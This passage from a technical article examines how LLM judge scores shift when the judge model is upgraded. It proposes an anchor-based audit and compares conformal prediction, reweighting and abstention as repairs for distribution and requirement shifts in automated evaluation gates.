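The experiment used 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, along with the original reviewers' ratings and checked lists of flaws. The 48 anchors included 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones. Three pairs of open models scored the proposals with the same prompt. The table gives changes in standard deviations (SD). Rank agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

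| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average score, other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (uncertain) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old and new version | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
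| Rank agreement, each version with itself | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| Top 30% of proposals replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The newer judges were not consistently stricter. Zhang and Yang classify the change in Qwen as mainly one of origin, the change in Gemma as one of order, and the change in Mistral as a loss of resolution. Some of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals is noise, because each judge's scores also vary when it scores the same proposals twice. Beyond that noise, switching to the newer version increased turnover by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

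The new version of Gemma scored the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 SD lower than the old version did, and those they had rated highest 0.43 SD higher. These changes largely cancel out, so the average can mislead. For both Gemma and Qwen, a straight-line map fitted to all the scores removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. But a firm might not want to restore Gemma's old ranking, because the new version's ranking was closer to the reviewers' ratings than any other judge's in the study (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35).

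Mistral 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a different justification for each one, and its lists of defects distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did, so the failure was limited to the final score. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores, and on a code review task the same model still distinguished good code from bad.

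The researchers also tested whether the gap between the versions came only from differences in their information about the proposals. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD. Irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much, so the presence of a list apparently mattered more than its content.

### The audit and its actions

Based on these results, Zhang and Yang propose running an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors before the new judge scores anything important.

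| Check, in this order | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the items get one score, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of verdicts change at the threshold | Calibrate on the anchors |

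They set the thresholds after seeing data from the three open pairs, then applied them unchanged to two commercial ones. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 and 12.5% of verdicts changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was larger (0.73 SD) and 32.7% of verdicts changed. A map fitted on the anchors reduced the share of changed verdicts to 19.1%, but it could not change which proposals were in the top 30%. DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model, and the audit again recommended calibration.

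The check on order seems too sensitive as written. All three open pairs would trigger it, including Qwen, which the study treats as a case for calibration. So would the GPT pair, whose versions agreed at 0.85 on the anchors while each agreed with itself at about 0.9. The tests on the commercial pairs used only the checks for resolution and for changed verdicts, so a firm that followed the table literally would rescore more often than Zhang and Yang did. Rescoring need not cover every proposal, though. For Qwen, rescoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the rest raised the F1 score against the new judge's own top 30% from 0.777 to between 0.901 and 0.944.

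About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly, provided the set deliberately included both sound and flawed items. Switching to another developer's judge was usually more disruptive than upgrading within a family, and replaced 40% to 77% of the top group. An upgrade may bring no benefit. Zhang and Yang cite an earlier audit of Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, in which only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion clearly improved accuracy.

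When a judge produces too many ties, asking it to compare items directly may recover the lost distinctions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of comparisons. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but picking the highest-scored of four answers achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. In a separate test with pairs of answers, direct comparison raised that share from 21% to 61%, although some of the pairs were deliberately easy.

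The version-shift study kept the standard fixed and changed the judge. Zhang and Yang did not test the reverse case, a requirement change, so applying their categories to it is an inference. The same mathematics applies, because in both cases the question is whether a function of the old scores can produce the new verdicts. If management becomes stricter about everything, the firm can raise the threshold. If management bans headings, the old scores rank documents in the wrong order and the firm needs new scores. If the gate is neutral about length and management imposes a page limit, a memo that meets the limit and a report that exceeds it can have the same score, which corresponds to a loss of resolution. The firm would again need anchors relabeled under the new rule to tell these cases apart.

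### Guarantees that need similar data

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to an evaluator's scores without changing the model. Suppose people have scored 99 items that a judge also scored. The method sorts the judge's 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 8 points. If the judge gives a new item 70, the reported range is 62 to 78. If the new item comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the human score. The width can also vary between items. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar built such ranges for judges of news summaries and found that scores with wider ranges tended to be less reliable.

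The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means the labeled and new items could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. A switch from reports to memos violates this requirement. For an accept-or-reject gate, the method keeps every verdict to which the gate assigns at least a minimum probability. It sets that minimum so that the correct verdict is kept for at least 90% of labeled items. On the invented gate's old reports, the minimum is 0.43. If both verdicts are kept, an editor decides.

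| Cues present | Share of reports | Share of memos | Verdicts kept | Verdicts kept after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and headings | 39% | 2.5% | good | good |
| Headings only | 21% | 2.5% | good or bad | good or bad |
| Content only | 11% | 47.5% | bad | good or bad |
| Neither | 29% | 47.5% | bad | bad |

The method keeps the correct verdict for 92% of reports but only 52% of memos. It sends hardly any memos to an editor because the gate's wrong rejections have high enough confidence scores to skip review.

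The last column shows the standard remedy for input shift. Each labeled item gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so old reports that resemble memos count for more. Reports with the content cue only make up 11% of the old data and 47.5% of the new, so each counts about 4.3 times. The minimum probability falls to 0.36, and the method then keeps the correct verdict for 90% of memos by sending half of them to an editor. This success is partly luck. Reweighting assumes that items with the same cues are equally likely to be good in both periods, but only 36% of the old reports with the content cue only were good, compared with 80% of the memos.

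Weights are also hard to estimate in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested reweighting on paraphrased text, with a target of 90% coverage. Reweighting raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% for one classifier. For three others, the estimated weights were nearly the same for every item, because the texts' numerical representations had too many dimensions for the number of samples. The test items also had the opposite label from the calibration items, so the experiment did not isolate input shift.

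*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) converts each input into a short structured description of whatever explains the judge's errors, then calculates the weights by comparing these descriptions instead of whole texts. When the judged model, the way it responded or the topic changed, coverage was closer to the target than with the competing methods. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses the method to put ranges around rewards while a language model is being trained and its answers keep changing. *CS-WCP* (2026) handles changes in the mix of incoming work more simply, by dividing items into fixed groups and allowing for uncertainty in the groups' new shares.

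Reweighting can't repair a pure requirement change. The incoming documents stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about a model whose answers change under pressure from other agents while the questions stay identical. Restoring the guarantee requires people to label a new calibration set under the new rule.

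### Letting the evaluator abstain

An evaluator can also pass uncertain items to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this limits errors when a language model chooses among listed options. A small additional model estimates the risk that the choice is wrong, and the system answers only if that risk is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers test candidate thresholds on labeled data, starting with the strictest and moving to more lenient ones. They keep the last one for which they can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the answers are wrong.

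The researchers then measured errors in nine shifted settings, including new subjects, changed proportions of each answer and reworded options. With three training runs each, this made 27 tests per model. The table shows the average share of items answered, the average share of those answers that were wrong, and the number of tests in which more than 10% of answers were wrong.

| Rule for answering | 0.6B model: answered / wrong / tests over 10% | 4B model: answered / wrong / tests over 10% |
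|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 |
| Conformal set contains one option | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 |

The learned risk score kept errors under the limit more often than the model's own confidence did. Conformal sets did poorly partly because they guarantee that the correct option is usually in the set, not that single-option answers are usually right. The full system also measures how far an input is from earlier data and can apply a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but this made little difference. With an error target of 5% instead of 10%, the system abstained on almost every shifted input.

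Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never seen. On bank customers' questions and financial news, for example, even the choices in which the smaller model was most confident (the top 5%) were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

Another of their tests more closely resembles a change in requirements. They removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, and the full system still answered about 60% of the items. When only the rule changes, abstention has the same weakness as sending a judge's least certain items to GPT-4. The gate in the invented example still gives a long report with both cues a 92% probability of being good, so no editor sees it.

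### Which repair for which shift

| What changed | Repair that can work | New labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good items only | Pass-rate correction with the old error rates; threshold adjusted to the new share | None, apart from a small check that the error rates still hold |
| Kind of item, with the order of scores largely intact | Separate threshold or score map for the new kind | About 50 to 200 graded items of the new kind, including rejected ones |
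| Kind of item, with enough similar items in the old data | Reweighted conformal ranges, with unclear items sent to a person | None to calculate the weights; some to check the result |
| Kind of item, with the order of scores changed | Score map that uses additional features, or retraining | Graded items for each important combination of features |
| Requirement, uniformly stricter or more lenient | New threshold | Items near the threshold, graded under the new rule |
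| Requirement, with the order reversed for some items | New rubric, retraining, boundary-pair training or a relabeled case library | Items whose verdict reverses, and similar items whose verdict doesn't |
| Requirement, based on something the score doesn't register | Separate check, such as a page count | A few items to test the check |
| The judge itself | Calibrate, rescore or withhold, depending on the audit | Around 24 to 48 anchors known to be sound or flawed |

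Several rows can apply at once. When the consultancy switches to two-page memos, a program can enforce the page limit, and a lower threshold can stop the gate from rejecting good memos for lacking headings. The firm can choose that threshold using the same 100 graded rejections that reveal the problem. If the firm also bans headings, a program can enforce that too. But if it asks for something that neither a program nor the old score can detect, such as advice a busy client could act on at once, editors will have to label new examples for a different evaluator.
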